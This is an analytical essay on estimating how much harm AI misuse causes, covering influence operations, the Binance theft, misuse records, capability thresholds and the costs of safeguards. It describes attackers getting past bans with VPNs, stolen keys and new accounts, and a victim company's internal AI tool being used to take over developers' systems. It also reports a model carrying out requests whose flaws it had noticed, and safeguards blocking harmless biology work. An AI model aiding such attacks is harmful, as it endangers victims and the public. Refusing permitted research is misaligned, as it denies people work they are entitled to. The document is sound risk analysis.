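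Damage can also be so uneven across incidents that yearly totals are of little use. On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. If a thousand smaller thefts that year had averaged $1 million, the Binance theft would make up 86% of the total. A model that increased the number of small thefts by half would add $0.5 billion, but nobody would notice the increase because the total depends so heavily on whether one enormous theft happens.

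### Using AI in a campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two political influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. In one, Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and tried mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's material was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But they mainly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

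OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A level 1 campaign stays within one community or platform, while a level 6 campaign triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*). OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5, the first it has given. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, cites fact-checks and official denials as signs of the campaign's reach, including a denial by the Bolivian government after a fake recording about water supplies.

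That rating of 5 covers everything the campaign achieved, including what its money, staff and false research centre contributed. It therefore does not isolate AI's effect, especially since the operators used AI so much for paperwork. Wide circulation also does not show that anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says their effect on public opinion is still an open question.

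The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists and to pitch them to editors. It placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, and OpenAI rated this part a 4. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention and which OpenAI rated a 2. Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 covert campaigns OpenAI has exposed, OpenAI sees those that get into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. If so, access to editors limits these campaigns more than the supply of text does.

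OpenAI judged that, overall, both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Making the work easier could still increase harm. If AI cuts the cost of a campaign by 20%, the same budget pays for 25% more campaigns. It isn't known whether the operators spent their savings that way, and their own records of what they achieved are unreliable, since OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

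Lack of visible reach isn't conclusive either. In an earlier case, OpenAI rated the public part of an operation at the low end of level 2 but had too little evidence to assess the covert part.

The number of incidents that involve AI is very different from the number that AI causes. Suppose a country has 1,000 frauds a year before fraudsters adopt AI and 1,050 afterwards, and that 630 of the 1,050 involve AI. AI is then involved in 60% of frauds, but if nothing else has changed, it has added only 50, or about 5% of the new total. Most of the 630 replaced frauds that people would have committed by older methods. As AI becomes an ordinary office tool, the share of crimes involving it will approach 100%, whatever its effect on the amount of crime.

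### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

Binance's own investigators described a five-month attack in a report summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). They said the attackers compromised employees' computers, in one case through a fake job interview. On October 20, the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems, and they stole the money nine days later. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group, though North Korea denies it.

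Before that report came out, Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a South Korean lawyer, wrote in a column that AI use was unconfirmed but that the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, because they had broken into one of the world's best-defended exchanges. The severity of a crime is weak evidence of AI use, since skilled people have long managed serious thefts without it. Lee also warned that a company's own AI could become a route for attackers, which was closer to what Binance later described.

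Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, drew a different lesson from the findings. He argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the new element and that the attackers' other steps were classic techniques. "None of it required a model," he says of those steps. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, put more weight on the attackers' use of AI, telling the Oxford Union that it was aiding them (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Both men may be right, since attackers can use AI for work that doesn't require it.

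None of these accounts gives the amount of harm that AI caused. For that, someone would have to estimate q, the chance that the thieves would have stolen the same sum without the internal AI tool. The expected loss due to the tool is then

(1 − q) × $6.3 billion.

The tool accounts for $0.63 billion if q is 90% and $3.15 billion if q is 50%. Segal's argument is evidence that the other steps were possible without AI, but it doesn't show whether the attackers would have reached those two developers some other way. The estimate also depends on counting the full $6.3 billion as the harm. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by November 3, so a study that counted only what the thieves could keep would start from a figure 45% lower.

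The case also involves a kind of harm that no uplift trial measures, because trials give a model to people playing the attacker and the AI at Binance belonged to the victim. Releasing a model can add to harm because companies install it and give it access to their systems, even if attackers learn nothing from it.

### From incidents to records

An incident enters the public record as AI misuse only if someone notices it, works out that AI was involved, and publishes it. Suppose 200 such incidents happen in a year, people notice half of them, investigators recognise AI's part in 40% of those, and companies publish a quarter of the recognised cases. The record will contain 10 cases (200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). If investigators instead recognise AI's part in 80%, the record will contain 20 cases, even though the amount of harm is the same.

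People also have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a fake interviewer tricked them can't report it without admitting that they were looking for another job. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but the incentive exists at any company whose staff could be approached this way. Developers, meanwhile, can't monitor people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

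Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than would have been caused without it. That is the right quantity, but investigators can observe only what happened with AI and must judge what would have happened without it. They judged, for instance, that some of the hacking campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't represent misuse in general.

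Even the detailed data on one of the fraud cases leave out how much harm was done and how much AI contributed to it. An app studio in China used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them lost money, or how much. The studio also employed real people, with about one real profile for every three artificial ones. If it could have reached only a quarter as many people without AI, then AI in general would account for 18,750 of the 25,000 contacts. But Claude's marginal contribution would be zero if another company's model could have run the personas equally well. The studio was already using several companies' models for other parts of the work.

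Counting accounts is also a poor way to count attackers. One account in Anthropic's biology cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Other attackers used stolen access keys, so their activity looked like that of the keys' legitimate owners. One criminal group sold what its customers believed was cheap access to Claude but secretly sent their requests to a different model, so a criminal could sincerely misreport which model they had used.

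Bans can move misuse elsewhere without reducing it much. When Anthropic blocked accounts that it linked to Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. Misuse can also move between companies. If a ban stops 100 incidents on one company's models and 80 of them happen on another's instead, the first company records 100 fewer incidents, but the total falls by only 20. A developer therefore can't estimate the benefit of its safeguards from its own misuse figures alone.

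Trends are hard to interpret for the same reasons. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify. The share at medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

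The odds that an account in the sample was at medium risk or higher rose from 0.50 to 1.28. Detection alone could explain this rise only if Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, had grown about 2.5-fold (1.28 ÷ 0.50). That would be a large change in six months, but it is possible if investigators began to concentrate on the worst accounts. The researchers also saw a shift towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered, which is evidence of a real change in how people used Claude. Neither finding measures how many more break-ins succeeded.

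### When there is nothing to count

Researchers can study many cybercrime incidents, but for biological attacks they may have only suspicious activity to study. In one 30-day sweep, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts associated with adversarial states' institutions, but most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't treat its biology cases as evidence that AI-assisted attacks are imminent.

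It would be just as wrong to treat an empty record as evidence that there is no risk. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). At the usual 95% level, the highest rate compatible with an empty record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

λ ≈ 3 ÷ T.

Three years without an attack are compatible with a true rate as high as about one a year. The rate could be even higher if investigators recognise only some of the attacks that happen.

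| Years with no recorded attack | Highest rate, all attacks recognised | Highest rate, half recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year | 6 a year |
| 3 | 1 a year | 2 a year |
| 10 | 1 in 3 years | 1 in 1.7 years |
| 30 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 5 years |

These are upper limits, not best guesses. Biological attacks were rare before AI, so it is reasonable to expect a rate much lower than one a year. But earlier years are weaker evidence if models have only recently become good enough to help. If only the past year's models could make a difference, three years without an attack provide only one year of relevant evidence, and the limit rises to three attacks a year.

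The same reasoning applies to new products. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period it reviewed, and the models' stronger safeguards may well be why. But by the end of August 2026, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about two months. Finding no cases in that time is compatible with a rate of up to 18 serious cases a year, even if Anthropic would have caught every one.

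Detecting a change in a rare event takes far longer than bounding its rate. Suppose a type of attack used to happen once in 20 years and AI doubles the rate. Researchers would need 180 years of data, long enough to expect nine attacks at the old rate, to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Crypto thefts are much more frequent. At the three or four a day that Zhao mentioned, one year of data would be enough to detect a 10% rise if thefts were independent of one another. But researchers couldn't tell from the count alone whether AI, the price of bitcoin or something else had caused the rise.

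### Releases and shutdowns as natural experiments

Economists often study policies that reach some places before others, and a model that launches in one region first offers a similar opportunity. Suppose recorded frauds rise from 100 to 120 per million people in a region that gets the model early, and from 80 to 90 in a region that has to wait. The usual estimate, called difference-in-differences, is

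(120 − 100) − (90 − 80) = 10 frauds per million.

This assumes that, without the release, frauds in the early region would have risen by the same number as in the late region. Assuming the same percentage rise instead gives a different estimate. Frauds in the late region rose by 12.5%, which would have brought the early region to 112.5 and made the estimated effect 7.5 instead of 10. Because other models stay available in both regions, this approach could estimate what one release adds to the existing models, which most trials can't.

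Attackers rarely stay in the group that a company's launch plan assigns them to. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, but the Russian operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The victims may also live in a different region from the attackers. Researchers need to know where the attackers were to sort incidents by who had access to the model, but for most frauds their location is unknown.

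The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 avoids the problem of location, because Anthropic disabled both models for everyone for almost three weeks. But an effect on crime would be very hard to detect. Suppose 10,000 frauds normally happen in a period of that length, the models contribute to 2% of them, and four fifths of the affected fraudsters switch to another model. The shutdown would then prevent 40 frauds, while the difference between two such periods would vary by about 140 through chance alone. Delays make detection even harder, because an attack that the shutdown disrupted might have affected the crime figures months later. The Binance attackers, for example, began in June and stole the money in late October.

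Natural experiments are more likely to work where the harm is frequent, quick and easy to trace to its source. Comments from fake accounts might qualify, because platforms can see when each account posts. Even if a developer chose its early users at random, it would need other companies' help to count what those users did outside its product.

### Multiplying attempts, stages and consequences

Since records can't supply the quantity that matters for rare catastrophes, analysts build it up from parts. In the simplest model, an attack has several stages and fails if any stage fails:

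expected harm a year = attempts a year × P(stage 1) × P(stage 2) × … × average damage of a success.

If an attack has five stages, each with a 40% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all five is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a stage, which is close to the best guess for a typical laboratory task in the Active Site trial, the effect on the chance of completing the attack would depend on how many stages AI helped with.

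| Where the 1.4-fold gain applies | Overall success | Extra successes from five attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.0% | none |
| One stage | 1.4% | one in 49 years |
| All five stages | 5.5% | one in 4.5 years |

A modest 1.4-fold gain at each of five stages multiplies overall success by 5.4 (1.4^5). A trial of one stage can't show which row applies. Multiplying also magnifies uncertainty. The 95% interval for the laboratory figure ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Overall success would be 0.2% if the true value were at the bottom of that interval for every stage, and 100% if it were at the top. The range would narrow to roughly 1.4% to 24% if the errors at different stages were unrelated, but some of the error is probably shared because every stage involves the same models and the same kinds of people.

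Multiplying the average success rates for each stage can give a badly wrong answer even when each average is correct. Suppose an attack has five stages, and half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each stage 70% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 40% per stage, and multiplying the averages gives an overall success rate of 1%. The true rate is 8.4%, nearly all of it from the skilled half, so the estimate is about eight times too low. The correct input for each later stage is the success rate among people who completed the earlier ones, who are more skilled on average than the people who started.

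Retries also raise an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who can try each stage three times, with independent results, has a 78% chance of passing each stage and a 30% chance of completing all five. Attackers may also have more than one route to the same harm. A model that leaves out retries and alternative routes will tend to underestimate the chance of harm, and one that treats each stage in isolation may miss delays and chances for the police to intervene.

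Trials can inform the stage probabilities for the stages that researchers can safely test. The number of attempts is mostly a matter of judgement, because failed attempts often go unnoticed and nobody can observe how many people would try if success became easier. For catastrophes without close precedents, the damage per success is also a matter of judgement. If attempts, success and damage could each be wrong by a factor of 3, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in the worst case, or more realistically by a factor of about 7 (3^√3) if the errors are independent. The calculation can still help show which input matters most, and to do it people have to state assumptions that they would otherwise leave vague.

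### Scoring cyber risk

Guru and colleagues' analysis of banned accounts includes a quantitative cyber risk model of another kind, the AI Risk Enablement Score. It rates each account from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

| Part | Maximum | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The actor's intent, skill, evasion of detection and other intelligence |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model can enable the harm, and the riskiness of the interface |
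| Impact | 30 | Classifier scores and investigators' view of actual or potential consequences |

Several inputs to the score depend on judgement. Claude grades the actor's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, investigators assess consequences that may not have happened, and the score's developers chose how many points each part is worth. The observed inputs are mainly what people asked Claude to do and which tools they used.

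Because the score adds its parts, an actor could get 70 points with no impact, whereas a model of expected harm would multiply the parts and give zero. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. That 20% difference can't be read as 20% more harm, because the score has no unit of harm and doesn't include the number of attackers. Leaving out the skill component hardly changed the ranking of accounts (the rank correlation was 0.96), so the ranking looks stable and therefore useful for deciding whom to investigate first. Testing whether it predicts harm would require data on what victims lost.

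### Asking forecasters for the final number

Instead of estimating every stage, researchers can ask people to forecast the harm directly. The Forecasting Research Institute did this alongside the Active Site trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 people took part: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results came out, they predicted how many novices would complete the three core laboratory tasks.

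| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people overestimated how well novices would do, with or without AI. Virologists were the least accurate, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Perhaps people with years of experience forget how hard this work is for a beginner.

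Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so their closer agreement isn't independent confirmation.

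The forecasters then considered a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. If a trial found this, their median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory went with slightly more than a doubling of the forecast risk. This could happen if about a third of the original risk came from people whose chances would rise fivefold, while the rest stayed the same (⅔ + ⅓ × 5 ≈ 2.3). The unaffected part might include laboratory accidents, which the survey counts as human-caused, and attacks by experts who don't need the help.

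The 0.4-point difference is a conditional forecast, not the causal effect of releasing a model. If AI raised novices' success fivefold, models would probably also be better at planning, speeding up legitimate research and helping to develop vaccines, and the forecasters may have taken all of that into account. Every step from the trial to the outbreak rests on judgement, including the estimate of how many people would try.

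It is hard to say how far to trust that judgement. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a lower outbreak risk, with a median of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards, but skill at forecasting a laboratory trial may not carry over to forecasting a catastrophe. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeating it would test those predictions within months. An outbreak with a probability of 0.3% a year would happen about once in 333 years, so what happens in 2028 will provide almost no evidence on whether 0.3% was a better forecast than 0.2%.

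## How mixing up these quantities misleads release decisions

Many developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger protections. The thresholds differ in whose success counts and what it is compared with, so a sound result can still be the wrong evidence for a particular threshold.

### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical in several fields.

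| Threshold | Whose success | Compared with | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | A trial on novices |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | The same team with a world-leading specialist | A trial of the model against a specialist |
| OpenAI High (biology) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | A trial on novices whose control group has only older tools |
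| OpenAI Critical (cybersecurity) | The model itself | Nothing | Tests of the model against well-defended systems |

CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology concern similar people, but only OpenAI's wording includes a comparator. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many thresholds leave it unclear whether the comparison group already has AI. Neither developer says how large the effect must be. If a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 7%, reasonable people could disagree about whether that help was "significant" or "meaningful".

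OpenAI's Critical level for biology combines two quantities. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process using laboratory equipment without human intervention. Measuring the first would require a trial with experts, while the second would require a test of the model alone.

Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold on May 26, 2026, two weeks before it launched Claude Mythos 5. Under the earlier wording, which *CB Threat Models* reproduces, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Now the model has to "functionally substitute" for the world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model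 of concern" and, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, regards it as a clarification.

The two wordings describe different quantities, though. Suppose a team would succeed 2% of the time alone, 8% with the model and 20% with a world-leading specialist. The model makes the team four times as likely to succeed, which most people would call significant help. But it adds only a third as much as the specialist would ((8 − 2) ÷ (20 − 2)), so it doesn't substitute for the specialist. The new wording is broader in another way, because the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. The revision therefore doesn't simply loosen the standard, and judgements from April and June 2026 answer different questions.

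### Claude Opus 4: protections without proof of danger

Under the policy that applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with its standard protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply stronger protections, called ASL-3. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for known weapons, so it applied ASL-3 without having established that the model was dangerous. It is therefore a mistake to cite those protections as proof that Opus 4 could help novices build weapons.

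Whether a developer must add protections can depend on where the burden of proof lies. In the later trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 if individual scores varied as assumed earlier. Suppose a policy treats a true ratio of 2 or more as dangerous. Because the interval includes 2, the developer must add protections if the policy requires them unless the whole interval is below 2, but not if it requires them only when the whole interval is above 2.

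The burden of proof also affects how large a trial a developer has reason to run. Small trials rarely prove either danger or safety, so a developer that must add stronger protections only after proof of danger can avoid them by testing very few people. Requiring proof of safety before it can drop those protections gives it a reason to pay for a larger trial.

### Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic still assumes that a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold unless it can show otherwise. It treated Mythos 5 as having crossed it by default, because the model was generally stronger than earlier ones for which Anthropic had not ruled this out. For CB-2, it weighed the evidence on both sides and concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

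Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", which would be uplift. The model stayed below the CB-2 threshold because Anthropic didn't think it could replace most kinds of world-class expert. A reader who sees only "threshold not crossed" could easily conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic expected no uplift for experts.

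The strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed CB-2 was the crop-disease exercise, in which most of the generalist teams using the model outperformed specialists who also had it. Unless the model makes specialists worse, generalists who match specialists using it should also match specialists working without it, and that comparison is closer to what CB-2 is about. But six teams and one task are too few to settle the question.

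On the other hand, the model produced few new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. It often noticed scientific flaws in a request but carried it out anyway. Anthropic also gave weight to how much scientific and AI expertise people need to get the best results from the model. This is a good reason to expect novices to achieve less with it, but a well-resourced team could hire people with both kinds of expertise.

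Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic again concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed CB-2. It called its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient". In one test, the model analyses a small set of measurements and designs new RNA sequences. Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 skilled people who had two to three hours, and judged that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers. The model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small units of text that models process. With 24 hours, reports from earlier attempts and twice as many tokens, it did better on every measure. The short run's score is therefore a lower bound on what a determined team could get. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million tokens of output from those newer models costs $40, which is trivial for a well-resourced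 team.

Since a strong score on such tests can't rule out CB-2, the decision depended heavily on a few people's opinions. Chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. If those were the only ratings, the median was 3, and one more 0 would have cut it to 1.5. The biologists' median was 2. No expert has given any Claude model a 4.

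Anthropic also had some of its science fellows try to design a dangerous agent with the model. Their plans were only marginally feasible because of gaps in the protocols and operations. This is somewhat reassuring about people like the fellows, but less so about a team that could hire others to fill the gaps. METR, an outside group, assessed the model's ability to automate AI research, but Anthropic disclosed no comparable assessment of the model's biological risk.

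In November, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model. The earlier estimate for Mythos 5 was 72.5 days, but the tasks were different, so the lower figure doesn't show that the newer model saved less time. Most participants also said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, but a real team would have far longer. The result most relevant to CB-2 was that no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

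The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model probably did not cross CB-2, but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have changed its conclusion. He doubts that this way of testing will catch a sudden jump in ability before it matters. His criticism seems fair, because without a criterion fixed in advance, each model can look like a modest improvement on the last, and nobody can tell how many more such improvements it would take to reach the threshold.

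In all three cases, Anthropic applied wider biology safeguards even though it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, so the label mattered less than it might seem. gentic.news argues that a single final threshold biases developers towards judging that it has not been crossed, and proposes intermediate warning levels. Anthropic's wider safeguards already work somewhat like a response to such a level, but a written warning level would also bind the company when it was less inclined to be careful.

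Anthropic handled uncertainty about influence campaigns differently from uncertainty about biology. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the second tier of Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people. Anthropic is right that the score doesn't establish danger. But when a biology result is inconclusive, Anthropic assumes that the model has crossed CB-1, and readers would need to know why it doesn't make a similar assumption here.

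### Five inferences and what they lack

Each of these inferences starts from a true result and reaches a conclusion about a different quantity.

| Inference | Missing premise | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a high benchmark score, so it is dangerous | People can turn its answers into harm and couldn't get the same help elsewhere | Trials with people, including a group that has the existing models |
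| A trial found no significant effect, so the model is safe | The trial would have detected any effect large enough to matter | An interval that excludes such an effect, for the relevant people and model |
| People with several models did much better, so this model is to blame | They would have done worse without this model | A trial that withholds this model at random |
| The release adds little, so it is harmless | Both the addition and the total risk are acceptable | Estimates of attempts and damage, and monitoring of the total |
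| Nobody has reported an incident, so the model is safe | Harm would have happened by now and someone would have recognised it | A longer record, and tests of how often investigators catch simulated misuse |

A high benchmark score may barely change the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and that 99% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones pass a benchmark. A model that fails then has only a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, but a model that passes has a 10.9% chance, barely above the original 10%. Anthropic treats a score on the Virology Capabilities Test as notable if it at least matches the experts' average, and OpenAI's o3 had already beaten that average in April 2025. If nearly every new model passes this threshold, passing is little evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

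Whether a null result supports a release depends on the smallest effect that would change the decision. The Active Site trial ruled out a gain of 15 percentage points on the core laboratory sequence, but not a gain of 5. It therefore supports releasing the tested models without extra protections if the developer would add them only for a gain of 15 points or more, but not if a gain of 5 would be enough. A developer that sets this threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the trial rules out.

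Attributing the combined effect of several models to just one of them can lead to a pointless withdrawal, because the remaining models may provide the same help. It is also a mistake to dismiss a new model's contribution because the whole set produced only a small gain, since that model might have provided all of it.

A small marginal effect can still cause a lot of expected harm. Suppose a release adds 0.1 percentage points to the success rate of five attempts a year. That is 0.005 extra successes a year, or one every 200 years. If each success would kill 100,000 people, the release adds 500 expected deaths a year. The same 0.1-point increase would hardly matter if each success were a $100 fraud.

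A lack of recorded incidents is especially easy to misread when a model has safeguards, because the safeguards may have prevented incidents. A developer that relaxes them because no incidents have been recorded may allow the harm they were preventing.

### When caution is worth its cost

A developer can have good reason to add protections even when the model is probably harmless. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the expected loss if a dangerous model goes out without extra protections, e the share of that loss the protections would prevent, and C their cost. The protections are worthwhile if

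q × e × L > C.

They therefore break even at q = C ÷ (e × L).

Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in expected harm, and protections would prevent 80% of that harm but cost $100 million in lost research and other work. The protections are worthwhile if there is more than a 1.25% chance that the model is dangerous. If the chance is 5%, the developer should use them even though the model is 95% likely to be harmless, and even if no trial has found a significant effect.

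But the same formula can favour releasing the model without the protections. If they cost $1 billion, the break-even probability rises to 12.5%, and a 5% chance of danger no longer justifies them. The harms of caution matter even when a catastrophe is possible. Blocking biology questions can delay treatments, and it can increase biological risk if it slows work on vaccines or disease surveillance.

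An overall average can hide how often safeguards block harmless requests from a particular group of users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If biologists accounted for 1% of sessions, the safeguards could trigger in every session with a biologist and the overall rate could still be below 5%. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz described the range of biology questions that went to an older model as "sometimes comically" broad.

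More precise safeguards can cost less. In Anthropic's tests, its new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the fallback model. If the $1 billion cost fell by the same proportion and the protections still prevented 80% of the harm, the break-even probability would drop from 12.5% to 1.9%. A 5% chance of danger would then justify the protections again. A better classifier can therefore change the right decision even if nobody learns anything new about how dangerous the model is.

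The hardest input to estimate is q, because trials don't measure it directly. Two careful people who agree on every trial result could still disagree about q because they expect different numbers of people to attempt an attack. Even if they agree on q, they could disagree about how much the protections hinder researchers. If a developer publishes its assumptions, readers can see which disagreement matters.

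### Trials take longer than releases

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, draws five lessons from it in an article for METR. The first is that careful trials don't fit commercial schedules. A rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company typically has a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Developers launched four leading models while the Active Site trial was running.

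He proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using them to check the benchmarks that developers can run on every model. If results come out every six months and each trial takes six months from choosing the models to publication, the newest results at any release would cover models that researchers chose six to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released four Mythos models between April and November 2026, so trials on that schedule might miss several in a row.

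Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can meaningfully reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can still tighten them, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. This reasoning doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, or to any model that could do intolerable harm before the next trial. In those cases, a developer without the evidence should wait for it or assume the worse result.

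When developers need constant evidence, he suggests running a continuous trial that recruits new participants and adds new models as they come out. He notes that most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward. But such a trial would update only the pooled-access estimate, not the estimate of what each new model adds.

Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. When to start developing safeguards is a separate question from when they must work reliably. Recent classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waits for a worrying result, even if it then acts immediately, may have to choose between delaying its model and releasing it with untested protections. Using safeguards early also gives engineers time to find gaps and block fewer harmless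 requests.

### Clearer claims and thresholds

Readers can use the claim template in the 2026 trial guidelines to find gaps in published results, because a claim that doesn't fit it often goes beyond the evidence. For Anthropic's chemistry trial of Mythos 5, the template would read, "Among PhD chemists given a weapons-related planning task, access to Mythos 5 changed graders' scores by [amount] compared with the internet alone," but Anthropic didn't report the amount. Readers can also use the template to spot exercises that had no comparison group.

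The template improves individual claims but can't make them relevant. A finding about chemistry students, however well worded, would still be weak evidence about a state weapons programme. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also states that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

One of the guidelines' statistical rules could be dangerous if developers used it for release decisions. To avoid false positives, the rule sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, ten times stricter than the usual one. In the earlier example of a trial with 25 people in each group, the chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation would fall from about 54% to about 13% under the stricter two-sided test. The stricter rule makes sense for deciding what science has established, but someone deciding whether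 to keep safeguards on should look at the whole confidence interval and the consequences of being wrong. The guidelines do recommend reporting the size of the effect and its confidence interval.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for benchmarks, would make it easier to check how a developer reached its judgement. It recommends that developers explain what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Following this recommendation for CB-2 would answer Mowshowitz's question about what result would have changed Anthropic's decision. The standard also recommends that developers predict how near-future models will perform, describe notable disagreements about the results, and report how long they had to interpret the results before release. If details are too sensitive to publish, it recommends showing them to an independent organisation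 and including that organisation's statement in the report.

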